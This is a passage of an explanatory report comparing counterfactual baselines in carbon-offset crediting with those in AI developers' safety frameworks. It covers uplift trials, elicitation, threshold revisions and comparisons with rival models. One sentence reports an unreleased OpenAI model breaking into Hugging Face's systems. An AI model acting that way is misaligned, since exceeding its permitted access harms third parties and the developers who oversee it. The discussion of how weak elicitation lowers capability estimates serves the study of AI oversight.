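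In their 2025 article, West and colleagues conceded that results obtained after the fact can depend on the method and that no single method is definitive. They wrote that researchers should test their results by varying their methods and data. But they maintained that independent studies still pointed the same way, and that developers' own baselines were much less reliable.

The two sides also disagree about why the project areas lost less forest than their countries as a whole. Mitchard and colleagues report that the project areas lost 0.21 percent of their forest a year, compared with 0.47 percent across the six countries, and take this as a sign that the projects may be working. West and colleagues argue that many projects are in remote places that few people would have cleared, in which case the loss would have been low without the projects.

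The critics did not defend the original baselines. They cited the Tanzanian project as an example of a bad synthetic control, because the control lost about 18 hectares a year while the project lost 7. Calyx Global replied that even if satellites had missed four fifths of the clearing, the project's historical loss would have been 35 hectares a year. The baseline for 2020 was about 15 times that, a gap the critics would have had to explain to defend it.

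### Later estimates

Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues (2024) pooled evidence across project types in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. According to the Max Planck Society's *Climate Impact of Carbon Crediting Projects Is Substantially Overestimated*, they used 14 studies covering 2,346 projects, plus 51 studies of similar projects that had not received credits. The credits involved totalled almost a billion tonnes, a fifth of all credits issued at that point. Probst and colleagues estimated that less than 16 percent represented real cuts.

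| Project type | Credits representing real cuts |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant cuts |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant cuts |

The HFC-23 plants that had manipulated their waste rates score highest, because they destroyed a gas they would otherwise have released. The overall figure of 16 percent depends heavily on which kinds of project researchers had studied, so the figures for each type are more useful. The result for wind farms isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove they cut no emissions.

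Two later studies of forest projects produced lower figures than the 25 percent. A 2025 study in *Science* by Tang and colleagues matched only 13.2 percent of credits to actual forest preservation, according to the science magazine Eos. About 19 percent of projects met their targets, according to Down To Earth's *Only 19% of REDD+ tropical forest offsets meet targets*. A study led by the Cambridge zoologist Tom Swinfield concluded that projects had sold about ten times as many credits as they should have. These studies look at some of the same projects with similar methods, so they are not fully independent. But Calyx Global used a different method, based on past deforestation nearby, to analyse almost 70 projects, and also found that many baselines were far too high.

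Julia Jones, one of Swinfield's co-authors, says in the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that many projects did slow deforestation, even though they sold too many credits. For example, a project could save 100 hectares of forest but claim credit for 1,000.

### A fixed baseline in California

California's climate law caps the emissions of large polluters, which can use forest credits to meet part of their obligation. The state publishes the average amount of carbon in the forests of each region, rather than letting forest owners choose their own reference areas. An owner whose land holds more than the average can earn credits for keeping it that way. This assumes that the owner might otherwise log the land down to the regional average.

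Suppose half of a region is wet forest, which normally holds 150 tonnes an acre, and half is dry forest, which holds 50. The regional average is 100. A family with 1,000 acres of ordinary wet forest can collect 50,000 credits for managing it just as its neighbours do. A family with dry forest would get nothing, so it doesn't apply. All of those credits may be spurious, even though the average is correct and nobody has lied.

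Badgley, Freeman, Hamman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, looked for this effect by combining project records with detailed forest inventories. They estimated that the coarse regional averages had produced about 30 million excess credits (range 20.5 to 38.6 million). These excess credits were worth about $410 million and made up 29 percent of the credits they analysed. They attributed the excess to developers being able to pick forests that naturally held more carbon than the regional average.

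The California Air Resources Board, which runs the programme, rejected the findings when ProPublica and *MIT Technology Review* reported them in 2021. It denied that landowners were gaming the system or that the estimated reductions were inflated. The landowners had followed the published rules, but the programme can issue spurious credits even when everyone does so, and the denial of gaming therefore doesn't address the main criticism.

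Badgley and colleagues may have understated the problem. They measured the error from averaging over different kinds of forest. They did not count credits issued to owners who would never have logged their land down to any average, though those credits are spurious too.

Van Benthem and Kerr recommended larger units because errors average out within them. California calculated the baseline over large regions but let owners enrol one property at a time, so the errors averaged out across the region but not among the properties that joined. Dividing the region by forest type would remove the 50,000 credits in the example, although owners would still know more about their own land than the state.

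### Verra's jurisdiction-wide baselines

Verra released a new method for forest projects, VM0048, in November 2023. Developers no longer choose a reference area. According to Verra's *Activity data availability*, the calculation works roughly as follows:

1. A contractor measures how much forest a whole country, state or province lost over about ten years, and a second contractor reviews the result.
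2. A contractor maps where future deforestation is most likely.
3. Verra divides the jurisdiction's expected deforestation across the map according to that risk.
4. A project's baseline is the amount that falls inside its boundary. It normally lasts six years.

In other words,

project's baseline = jurisdiction's expected deforestation × project's share of the risk

If a state has been losing 10,000 hectares a year and a project has 0.5 percent of the mapped risk, the project's baseline is 50 hectares a year. A developer can't get a higher baseline by citing a road somewhere else. If one place gets a larger share of the total, the others get smaller shares.

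The method still allows some errors. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) warns that a ten-year average will be too high where deforestation has been falling, as in parts of the Amazon. This would repeat the mistake that West and colleagues found in 2020. Developers still choose the figure for carbon per hectare and measure deforestation in their own projects.

Developers can also select forests where the maps overstate the risk, because Verra publishes free versions that they can study before deciding whether to register a project. The maps often don't account for who controls a forest, so a well-protected state reserve next to a fast-cleared area can get a high baseline. Developers have the most to gain from such forests, just as Californian owners did where the average understated their carbon.

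Existing projects could also benefit by filing early. They must switch to VM0048 at their next verification once their jurisdiction's map has been available for six months, but a project that files before then can use its old baseline once more. Calyx Global reported in April 2026 that some had done so. Only three of the five Peruvian projects then seeking verification would use the new maps, and probably none of the four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia would.

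Developers have long complained that outsiders' estimates overlook local threats. In *Science vs West*, an op-ed in Ecosystem Marketplace, the REDD+ company Everland said the synthetic controls in the 2023 study had left out important risk factors. A similar objection applies to a statewide map. If the government has just approved a road through a project, a map built mainly on past clearing may set the project's baseline too low.

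The new baselines could also reduce developers' revenue. Calyx Global's preliminary analysis of 15 Brazilian projects found that the projects could issue about 40 percent fewer credits on average, and some could issue at least 90 percent fewer. If a project had been issuing ten credits for each tonne of real reductions, a 40 percent cut would still leave six credits per tonne. When Calyx Global published the analysis, no project had yet received credits under VM0048, and most of the 97 existing projects were still waiting for a final map.

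Verra chooses the map makers, which removes the conflict that arose when each developer hired its own modellers. In May 2026 it selected Mitchard's company, Space Intelligence, as one of them (decarbonfuse, *Verra Selects Data Service Providers to Produce REDD Risk Maps*, 2026). Verra and the map makers share the fee that projects pay for a baseline. Verra also earns a fee on each credit issued, so it has some interest in keeping baselines high enough for projects to continue.

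### The Paris Agreement's downward adjustment

Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement created a successor to the Clean Development Mechanism. In May 2025, its UN supervisory body adopted a baseline standard, UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*. The standard allows three starting points: the cleanest available and affordable technology, the average of the best performers in the sector (at most the top fifth), or the site's own current or past emissions.

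A baseline that starts from the site's own emissions must come down immediately. The minimum reduction is a tenth of the gap between the baseline and the project's expected emissions:

adjusted baseline = baseline − 0.1 × (baseline − project emissions)

If uncertainty about the baseline would justify a larger reduction, the larger one applies. In each later year, the baseline must normally fall by at least 1 percent of its first-year level, whichever starting point the project used.

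*Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market*, a UN announcement carried by Scoop, gives the example of a baseline 10 percent below business as usual. The formula lowers the baseline by much less than that for projects that make small cuts. The table applies the minimum adjustments to two plants that would each emit 1,000 tonnes a year without the scheme.

| | Plant making a small cut | Plant making a large cut |
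|---|---|---|
| Emissions with the project | 900 tonnes | 100 tonnes |
| Baseline in year 1 | 990 tonnes | 910 tonnes |
| Credits in year 1 | 90 | 810 |
| Baseline in year 10 | 900 tonnes | 820 tonnes |
| Credits in year 10 | 0 | 720 |

The yearly reduction soon matters more than the first one. By year 10 the plant making the small cut earns no credits, even if it would still emit 1,000 tonnes without the project. A developer can reasonably object that this withholds credits for real cuts and makes modest improvements hard to finance. The standard allows exemptions when the adjustment would leave a project with no credits, but not for baselines that start from the site's own emissions. Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025) reports a challenge to the 1 percent rule and quotes the supervisory body's chair, Martin Hession, calling the new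 standards "quite radical and different". Carbon Market Watch (2025) had made the opposite complaint, that the draft's adjustment appeared too low.

The minimum adjustment offers little protection against an inflated baseline. Suppose the plant that emits 900 tonnes would have emitted 950 without the scheme, but its owner files a baseline of 1,000. The adjustment lowers this to 990, so the plant still earns 90 credits for a 50-tonne cut. If the baseline is uncertain by 5 percent, the uncertainty rule lowers it to 950, and the plant earns the correct 50 credits. But that uncertainty is also an estimate, and an owner who understates it can keep extra credits.

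The standard also requires a separate, cautious estimate of business as usual. This estimate must assume that everyone obeys the law and include policies due to start while the project is earning credits. Each year the project recalculates both figures and uses the lower one. This later recalculation could have corrected baselines like those in the Brazilian Amazon, which missed the effect of government policy.

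In October 2025, the supervisory body adopted the first method under the new rules, which covers landfill gas. According to Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body*, developers could submit projects from January 2026. Testing these baselines against outcomes, as West and colleagues did for forests, will require several years of data.

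## AI risk thresholds and uplift trials since 2023

AI developers have run several controlled trials like those Bushnell proposed for carbon credits. They give a model to some people but not others, then have both groups attempt a task needed to make a weapon. The difference between their results is the model's uplift. The control group represents a world without the model, so researchers can observe a baseline instead of imagining one. But the developer usually chooses what the control group may use and how much uplift counts as dangerous.

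### The first frameworks

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company set its own thresholds and tested its own models against them. OpenAI, for example, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and said it would release a model only if its risk was medium or below after safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

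Many of the thresholds are counterfactual. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls for stronger safeguards once a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The threshold doesn't specify a baseline for that help. Anthropic's 2023 policy had mentioned search engines and textbooks, and Google DeepMind's framework referred only to other means. OpenAI's 2025 revision uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, while Anthropic used those available in 2023 when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. ChatGPT came out between those dates, so a model no better than a 2023 chatbot gives no uplift on Anthropic's baseline but could give a lot on OpenAI's.

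### How an uplift trial works

A typical trial has five steps:

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about, such as students with little laboratory experience, or biologists who have never worked on weapons.
2. They split the recruits into two groups, ideally at random. The control group may use the internet. The other group may use the internet and the model, usually a version without safeguards, so that it rarely refuses.
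3. Both groups do the same task in the same amount of time. In most trials the task is to write a plan.
4. Graders score the plans against a detailed rubric. Some rubrics count critical failures, each of which would ruin the whole plan.
5. The developer compares the result with a pass mark.

The mark may be a ratio or a difference:

uplift ratio = model group's score ÷ control group's score

uplift difference = model group's score − control group's score

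Anthropic said in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it compared its models with the internet because the internet was the most easily accessible alternative. By 2025, though, an older chatbot was about as easy to access as a search engine.

| What the controls may use | Controls' score | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search engine without AI | 20 | 3.0 | 40 |
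| A search engine and a two-year-old model | 40 | 1.5 | 20 |
| A search engine and last year's model | 50 | 1.2 | 10 |

If the developer's limit is a ratio of 2, the new model crosses it only in the first row, although the same people wrote the same plans with the same model in all three rows.

Comparing each model only with the one before lets small increases add up unnoticed. If five models in a row each give 1.2 times the uplift of their predecessor, the fifth gives about 2.5 times (1.2⁵) the original uplift, even though no single step crossed the limit. A fixed baseline such as 2023 prevents this. The case for a more recent baseline is that it better measures how much releasing one more model adds to the danger. Developers disagree about whether that baseline should include rivals' models.

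### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They can remove its safeguards, have it reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), give it search tools, or take the best of many attempts (best-of-N). Skipping these steps usually lowers the model's score, and therefore the estimate of uplift.

When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to make a piece of AI software run faster, the model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the company's standard set-up and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, so the set-up alone determined whether the model appeared to have reached that level.

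It isn't always clear how much elicitation a test should use. On a set of hard biology questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when testers counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker would not know which of the 30 answers was correct. This argument is sensible but weaker for an attacker who can check some answers in a laboratory.

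A developer can lower its own estimate by putting less effort into its tests, and every number it publishes will still be accurate. Outsiders would find this difficult to prove because they would have to repeat the tests with more effort, using a version of the model without safeguards, which only the developer can supply.

### From no effect to a near miss

RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI both published trials in early 2024. RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. OpenAI recruited 50 biology PhDs and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 in addition to the internet. GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the PhDs and 0.25 points for the students. Neither organisation found a statistically significant effect.

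Anthropic's May 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 had a different result. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group had only basic internet resources, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The primer *Claude 4* reports average scores of 25 percent for the control group and 63 percent for the group using Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio was 2.53, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as the highest acceptable uplift.

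A ratio is very sensitive to the control group's score. If the controls had averaged 22 percent, the ratio would have been 2.9 and the model would have crossed the limit of 2.8. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower is enough to cause that change. If the controls had averaged 36 percent or more, no model could have reached the limit, because nobody can score above 100 percent.

Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out dangerous uplift, and released Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the company calling this a "precautionary and provisional" step. Bengio and colleagues report that other developers also added safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. These decisions are evidence that developers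 do not always read an uncertain estimate in their own favour.

Most developers had less evidence from uplift trials to draw on. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trials at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. The list evidently left out some older work, since OpenAI had run one in 2024.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Someone with a good written plan for a weapon may still be far from able to build it. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in a real laboratory, in which eight people carried out basic procedures, and saw no sign of uplift. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic then agreed to help sponsor a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

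*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. The control group had the internet, and the other group also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including search engines' AI summaries, so its members had something close to the internet before chatbots.

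Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Nine successes in total were too few to show whether AI helped. The true ratio of success with AI to success without it could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

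Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the controls, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before stopping. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

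Opus 4, one of the models in this trial, had raised scores on written plans by a factor of two and a half. The two results are compatible because the people, tasks and scoring were all different. They suggest that a large uplift on written plans can shrink in the laboratory, where both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model.

Elicitation was also modest. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The trial therefore underestimated the risk if real attackers would use AI more skillfully than the participants did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, partly because models have improved since.

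The trial's most useful lesson for other estimates may be that experts predicted the baseline badly. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the controls to finish the core tasks, and a survey of specialists and forecasters had predicted 12 percent. The actual figure was about a third of the planned figure and half of the survey's prediction. But the controls did much better than anticipated at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher.

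The researchers chose the control condition and success thresholds, and registered the design in advance. After the trial, but before learning which group each participant had been in, they lowered the threshold for one task to a fifth of its original level because of the limits of their set-up. The trial was more independent than a developer's own, but it had some ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted the funders about the design but gave them no authority over it.

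### The trials in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's published document about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe a recurring trial in which PhD biologists write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the task and a rubric that lists 18 possible critical failures.

In earlier rounds, Anthropic said that an average below 4.5 failures (25 percent) would be an important signal. In February 2026, it lowered that threshold to 1.8 failures (10 percent) in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, saying that, after further analysis and expert advice, it thought the new threshold better reflected the obstacles people face in carrying out a protocol. Because fewer failures indicate a more capable model, the change meant that a model had to be more capable to trigger the signal.

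| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures | Below 4.5? | Below 1.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 | Yes | No |

Opus 4.6 missed both the old mark and the new one, so the change did not affect its result. Two months later came Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports an average of 4.3 failures, which would have met the old mark but missed the new one.

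Anthropic may well have been right that a protocol with four fatal mistakes poses little threat. The practical stakes were also smaller than the table suggests, because by April the company was treating the trial as evidence about known weapons, for which it already applied strong safeguards. But in February it had counted the same trial as evidence about the next level up, where a pass would have called for stronger safeguards. A reader can't tell how the company would have weighed a result of 4.3 if it had kept both the old mark and the old classification.

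The pass mark also doesn't depend on the control group. Anthropic did include controls in the Mythos Preview trial. Six people had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. The Mythos group did significantly better than the internet group and made about a third fewer critical failures than the Opus 4.6 group. But the mark was a fixed number of failures by people using the model, so it measured how good their protocols were, not how much the model had improved them.

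An internet-only control group in 2026 does not quite match the 2023 baseline that Anthropic says it uses. The internet now includes pages that people have written with AI since 2023, and nobody can give a control group the internet as it was then.

A second trial, for Opus 4.6, covered novel biology. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to describe new laboratory methods. Half of them had access to the model, as in the usual design.

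Participants with the model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had said in advance that it would look for a significant difference and at least some complete successes. The graders judged no plan both highly creative and likely to succeed, so the results did not meet the second condition.

As the models improved, the comparisons became less rigorous. In June 2026, Anthropic gave seven PhD chemists Claude Mythos 5 and three others only the internet. It reported significant uplift, but a baseline of three people is very small. In another test, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological attacks, and the system card describes no control group for them.

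In another exercise for Mythos 5, six biologists were each paired with an expert in using AI, and each pair designed a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three pairs that had one. Each pair spent 16 hours on the task, and independent graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Counting 16 hours as two working days, this is a 36-fold speed-up. But nobody did the work without AI, so the baseline of 72.5 days is an expert guess, like the forecasts that overestimated how well the control group would do in the laboratory trial.

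Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on similar judgments. Seven of nine participants in its crop-disease exercise said they could not have completed the task without the model. Other experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The card reports no comparison group with only internet access for these exercises. Anthropic also said it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

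| Trial | Control group | Pass mark | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Internet only | Statistical significance | RAND |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Internet only | Statistical significance | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Internet only | Ratio of 2.8 | Anthropic |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Internet with AI blocked | Completing three core tasks | The researchers, after consulting funders |
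| Opus 4.6, novel biology, 2026 | Internet only | Significant difference and some complete successes | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview, virus protocol, 2026 | Internet only, or Opus 4.6 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5, chemistry, 2026 | Internet only | Experts' ratings of uplift | Anthropic |

### Looser commitments

Anthropic's 2023 policy named some tests in advance and required a margin of safety. The tests had to flag a model by the time it reached one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. The company also had to repeat its tests every three months.

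In October 2024 Anthropic revised its policy, replacing the named tests and the sixfold buffer with a requirement to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely available ways of improving finished models. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it fits what Anthropic did with Opus 4. But Anthropic also decides whether its own argument is good enough.

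Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy, and the entry for October 2024 discloses several lapses under the old rules:

- It had finished one round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy.
- In one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not make such precise predictions.
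- Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N.

Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. A three-day delay hardly matters, but missing elicitation biases scores downward, which favors the developer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the scores were far too low, but outsiders could not check this. The revision also relaxed some of the rules the company had broken. For example, it extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation.

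There is a good case for letting developers change their evaluations, because models have outgrown many of them. By 2026, Mythos Preview was beating the best human scores on every automated AI-research task that Anthropic had once used to rule out dangerous ability. A policy tied to those tasks would have flagged the model as dangerous, even though high scores were no longer strong evidence of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore does not specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The drawback is that a developer can pick its tests after seeing how the model performs, whereas American transfer pricing rules make a company commit to its method before any audit.

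Anthropic has also rewritten a threshold after its models arguably reached it. Its threshold for novel weapons used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" capable teams develop them. In the Mythos Preview card of April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this covered Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive. It said it had meant much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. The wording adopted in May 2026 applies only to a model that can "functionally substitute" for such scarce experts.

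The threshold's new wording is clearer about the danger it targets and harder to meet. In June Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not meet the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. Although the threshold did not require it, Anthropic restricted advanced biology research in the public version and reserved those abilities for vetted users.

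## Rivals' AI models as the baseline, 2024-2026

The control group in an uplift trial usually has internet access but no AI, whereas a real attacker can choose among many AI models, some free to download. If a rival's model already gives the same dangerous help, a developer can argue that releasing its own model adds almost no risk, even if that model gives far more help than the internet does.

Several companies have written this argument into their safety frameworks. It lets a company reduce its obligations by estimating how dangerous a rival's model is.

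### From open models to company policy

The debate over marginal risk began with open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model, remove its safeguards and keep a copy permanently. Some researchers and officials wanted to restrict such releases, partly because studies had found that chatbots would give users information useful for making weapons.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that much of this research hadn't examined how much open models add to the risk from closed models or existing technology. For example, a person who gets an answer from a chatbot might have found it with a search engine. They proposed a method that makes this comparison and also accounts for existing defences, since an email filter can stop a phishing message whoever wrote it. They concluded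 that the research so far was too thin to establish the marginal risk of open models, which didn't show that the risk was small.

In 2024 the comparison was used to debate whether governments should restrict a whole class of models. Company frameworks used it as a reason for a developer to relax its own rules. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, traces the change. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the policy allowed them if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such clause in their first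 frameworks and added one in 2025.

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found comparisons with rivals in at least six of those frameworks. The table gives Anthropic's rule as of July 2026 and the other companies' rules as of October 2025.

| Company | Date of document | What a comparison with rivals can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Help justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high |
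| OpenAI | April 2025 | Lower the safeguards a dangerous model needs |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Lower the security a model needs against theft |
| Meta | February 2025 | Keep a model below the critical threshold |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Reduce the uplift that counts, because the baseline includes open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Possibly the same, because the baseline is "existing tools, such as internet search" |

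Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison with rivals' models when they decide how dangerous a model is, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind make it later, when they decide how much protection a dangerous model needs. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. It narrowed its clause on rivals that September by removing this line.

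Meta's definition makes the critical threshold unusually hard to reach. A model is critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally capable models, and either one would let a small group build the same weapon, the group could do without one model by using the other. Read literally, the definition makes neither model critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

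### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause. It applies when another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. High means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means that it could open up new ones. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area if it meets three conditions:

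- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it should partly work. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40 percent. OpenAI could lower its rate to 41 percent but not to 39, so two companies with this clause could not keep undercutting each other. But the least careful developer still sets the floor for everyone else. If it releases an open model whose safeguards users can remove, almost any safeguard is more protective than that model's.

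Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, and considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" as one factor. The group assesses this risk by reviewing other companies' models and public evidence about their safeguards. The three conditions do not apply here, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

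The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework when it classed its new Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on the company's legal duties, has no provision for lowering safeguards because of a rival, but it supplements the Preparedness Framework and does not replace it.

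### The gpt-oss comparison

In August 2025 OpenAI published a comparison with rivals when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Because anyone can retrain an open model, OpenAI's researchers first did what an attacker might, training the larger model to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that was itself below the High threshold.

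The researchers also gave biology tests to open models from other developers. On most of the tests, at least one of these models scored close to the specially trained gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them.

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for the tests but not the rival models. This made it harder to show that gpt-oss added little, because the rivals might have scored higher with similar training. Outsiders could also download and test the rival models. OpenAI had already concluded that gpt-oss was below the High threshold, so that conclusion did not depend on the comparison.

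Once OpenAI released gpt-oss, the model became part of the next developer's baseline. A company with a slightly more capable open model could compare it with gpt-oss and truthfully report that the new model added little.

### The case for counting rivals

Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90 people a year from getting help with a weapon, and a rival offers an equally capable model with no safeguards. The number of people who really go without help is

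people denied help = people stopped × share who do not switch to the rival

If all 90 switch, the safeguards keep none of them from getting help. The company still pays for the safeguards, which probably also block some legitimate biologists. Similarly, guarding the model against theft does little good if spies can download an equivalent one for free.

Safeguards can also require a lot of computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing they need. A rival that skips such monitoring can use that computing power to train its next model or serve more customers.

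Anthropic has made the broadest version of the argument. It now describes catastrophic risk as a collective-action problem, in which no single developer can secure a good outcome alone. Suppose the most careful of three leading developers pauses for a year to build better safeguards while the other two continue. At the end of the year, the two less careful companies have the most capable models. The careful one has less revenue and fewer researchers, and it can no longer study the most capable models from the inside. Governments also have less reason to ask its advice. The pause removed one source of risk for a year, but it may have left the world in more danger afterwards.

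This argument relies on a counterfactual that is harder to estimate than a model's uplift. The company has to predict what its rivals would do if it paused, and it cannot observe this unless it pauses. Rivals might carry on at full speed, or they might slow down because they had less competition or because the pause persuaded a government to act. Every developer can also make this argument while regarding itself as the careful one.

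There is little evidence to settle the question. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. OpenAI paused part of its training for about two weeks that summer, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This suggests that a company can pause for two weeks on its own, but the pause was too short to test the effects of stopping for a year.

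### What Anthropic has to show

In 2025 Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

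In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with a list of protections it plans to maintain whatever its rivals do and a list of more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. For a model that crosses its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that such a model will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic could therefore carry out its own plan in full and still fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

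Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Its requirements increase as it relies more on such an argument.

1. Every risk report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total.
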